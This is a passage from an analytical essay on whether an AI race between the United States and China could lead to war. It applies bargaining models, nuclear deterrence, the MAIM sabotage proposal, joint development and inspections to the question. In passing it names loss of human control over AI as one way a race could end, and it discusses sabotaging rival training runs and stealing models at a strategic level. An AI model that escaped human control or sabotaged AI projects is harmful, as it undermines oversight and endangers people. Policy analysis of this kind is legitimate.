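- Fighting next year would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the leader will then have no reason to offer more than that.
- Even if the leader gave up everything this year, peace would be worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

So the follower attacks. The leader would promise it more to prevent the war, but both know that the leader could break the promise next year without penalty. If the follower's chance of winning fell only to 45%, peace would be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415 to it, and it would accept. It attacks if its chance would fall below about 43%.

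As Fearon points out, the follower in this example fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not an attack. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army, although Fearon thinks it made them more willing to risk war rather than causing one by itself.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the follower's chance of winning a war fell from 50% to 20% in six yearly steps of five points, it would never have a good reason to attack, because at each step peace could be worth slightly more than war. Powell (2006) finds that Fearon's commitment problems, including this one, share the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A slowly growing American lead could therefore leave China as weak as a sudden one would, without ever giving it a good reason to attack.

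*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that AI makes the commitment problem unusually severe. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any treaty it had signed, because nobody could punish it. The essay gives a more than 50% chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence, though this number is a guess rather than a calculation.

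*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* takes the same logic further. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve fastest, so its lead can only grow. The race then ends in one of three ways: a superpower dominates the world, people lose control of the AI, or a trailing power attacks first. An attack is likely if the follower can see or predict enough of the leader's progress to realise that it is running out of time. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the leader improves fastest, which leaves out the copying that has kept China only a few months behind in models. The conclusion also requires AI to overcome nuclear deterrence.

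The study also describes poor prospects for smaller countries. They may resort to what it calls a "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins without causing a war or losing control of its AI. Even if it did, nothing would oblige it to respect its allies' sovereignty. A third country might therefore join a bloc for protection long before anyone had a decisive lead, whatever it thought of that bloc's AI.

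### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear retaliation makes war much more destructive. In the example, suppose any war carries a 5% risk of a nuclear exchange that would do the follower damage equal to ten times the stakes. The expected damage from war rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so fighting now is worth −0.1. Peace is worth up to 0.1, so the follower no longer attacks.

But the terms of this peace are terrible for the follower. Fighting next year would be worth −0.4 to it, so the leader could then demand everything and the follower would give in. The example produces this result because it includes only the follower's potential losses, when the leader has cities to lose as well. If fear of nuclear war kept the leader from demanding more than 60% of the stakes, peace would be worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 to the follower. That is better than the 0.4 it could have got from the original, less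 destructive war.

Writing about nuclear weapons and AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. The Chinese government would presumably run greater risks to stay in power than the United States would to sell AI in China.

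AI could overturn this if it let the leader destroy the follower's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, or stop almost every bomb the follower fired back. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The follower could also add decoys and isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Fearon passes on a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in an inland lake. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into the country.

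This is a strong argument that no sane leader could be confident of disarming a well-prepared rival. Several of these countermeasures would take years, though, and the follower might not finish them in time if AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, as Aschenbrenner expects. Mueller adds that beliefs can be as dangerous as capabilities. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to become useless might attack.

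### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The trailing power could also launch an attack much smaller than a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to give one country sole control of superintelligence. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Since each side would expect this response, neither would try to race ahead.

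The three call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

If MAIM worked, a follower could stop a lead from becoming decisive without catching up. Claim A would then fail for military reasons, even if AI could improve itself faster than followers could copy it. Most of the critics doubt that MAIM would work.

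One difficulty is knowing when to attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious point at which China should decide that the United States has gone too far. A commenter defending the paper under their article suggests the point at which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved, and expects that stage to last for months and be noticeable from outside. I doubt the line would be so clear, since AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies and people could hand over the rest gradually. A trailing power that waited for certainty might also wait too long. In Sytsma's simulations, even strong denial rarely stopped a self-improving leader that was already five times richer.

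Outsiders can count data centres from space, but they can't see what runs inside them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials because better algorithms had made up for a lack of chips. Washington could also overestimate China's progress. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and attack for no reason. Better spying would reduce both errors, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal some of its research.

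It isn't clear that either side would dare to carry out the threat. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks are more feasible but do less damage, since the victim can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. They could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

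The options may also narrow over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and cyber defences could make AI projects very hard to sabotage quietly. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threatening to fire missiles, its most dangerous form.

Mazarr also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards. Nuclear deterrence depended on each side being able to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM requires a standing threat to strike first. He would rather have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to discourage attacks.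 Both proposals address American policy, but a follower could disperse and protect its own data centres too.

Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly across fields. The example with six small steps supports him, since a slow decline gives the follower no reason to attack. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes a slow decline less certain.

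A follower would probably rather steal a leading model than destroy it. Theft closes part of the gap, gives the thief something useful and is less likely to start a war. Theft counts as a form of sabotage in the reply defending MAIM, because it reduces the leader's advantage.

### Could the two sides build it together?

The commitment problem disappears if the follower doesn't become weaker. Fearon notes that a rising state may therefore want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, to avoid being attacked. Similarly, when one European power gained territory, the powers used to let the others gain some too.

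A joint AI programme would apply this idea to technology. The United States and China would develop the most advanced systems together, under shared control, and both would get the results at the same time. Supporters argue that the economic gains would be about as large as those from separate programmes, with much less danger of war or of losing control of the AI. The programme would also integrate the two countries as equals, at least for the most advanced models, without either having to give in.

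The earlier example shows both the appeal of a joint programme and the main obstacle to it. Suppose that the leader also loses 0.1 if there is a war, and that if there is peace, it lets the follower have everything in the first year.

| Outcome | Follower gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Joint programme, so the follower's chance stays at 50% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Leader pulls ahead unopposed, so the follower's chance falls to 20% | 0.19 | 0.81 |

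Both sides prefer the joint programme to war, but the leader would much rather pull ahead unopposed. It would agree to share only if it thought the follower was at least 66% likely to attack otherwise. If the leader's losses in a war would be ten times the stakes, about a 3% chance of attack would be enough. Nuclear weapons make war more destructive, so they make the leader more willing to share, but they also make the follower's threat to attack harder to believe.

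A joint programme is hardest to agree on when one side is far ahead, because that side has the most to give up. The trailing side may also distrust an offer to share, as Moscow distrusted the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. Agreement should be easier now, while the lag is a few months, than after a breakthrough. But governments may see no need to share until the danger is obvious, and by then the gap could be too wide.

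A joint programme also wouldn't stop either country from running a secret one of its own. Brundage suggests checking what each large stock of chips is used for, so that little computing power is left unaccounted for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about inspections because civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to each country's economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisably different, for instance by running them on separate hardware. This would do little about a civilian system powerful enough to be dangerous in itself.

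*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two ways to make promises more believable. Reliable lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, though they could still change their minds. Developers could also build a superintelligence that refused to help its own government overpower other countries. That would address the commitment problem directly, but the rival would need to confirm that the AI would refuse.

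### Forcing a bloc open, or keeping it closed

British and American warships forced Qing China and Tokugawa Japan to open to trade after the offer of better goods had failed. An AI lead could force China open in the same way only if it also let the leader defeat China's nuclear forces, or convinced Beijing that the leader could. That would be much harder to achieve than better models or even a much larger economy.

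Below that bar, nuclear weapons can keep a much poorer country independent, but they are far less useful for keeping a bloc together. Beijing couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over Malaysia's switch to American AI, and an arsenal doesn't give Huawei more chips to export. With a large lead, the United States could therefore win over most of China's partners and customers while China stayed outside the American bloc, along with any partner that has its own nuclear weapons, such as Russia.
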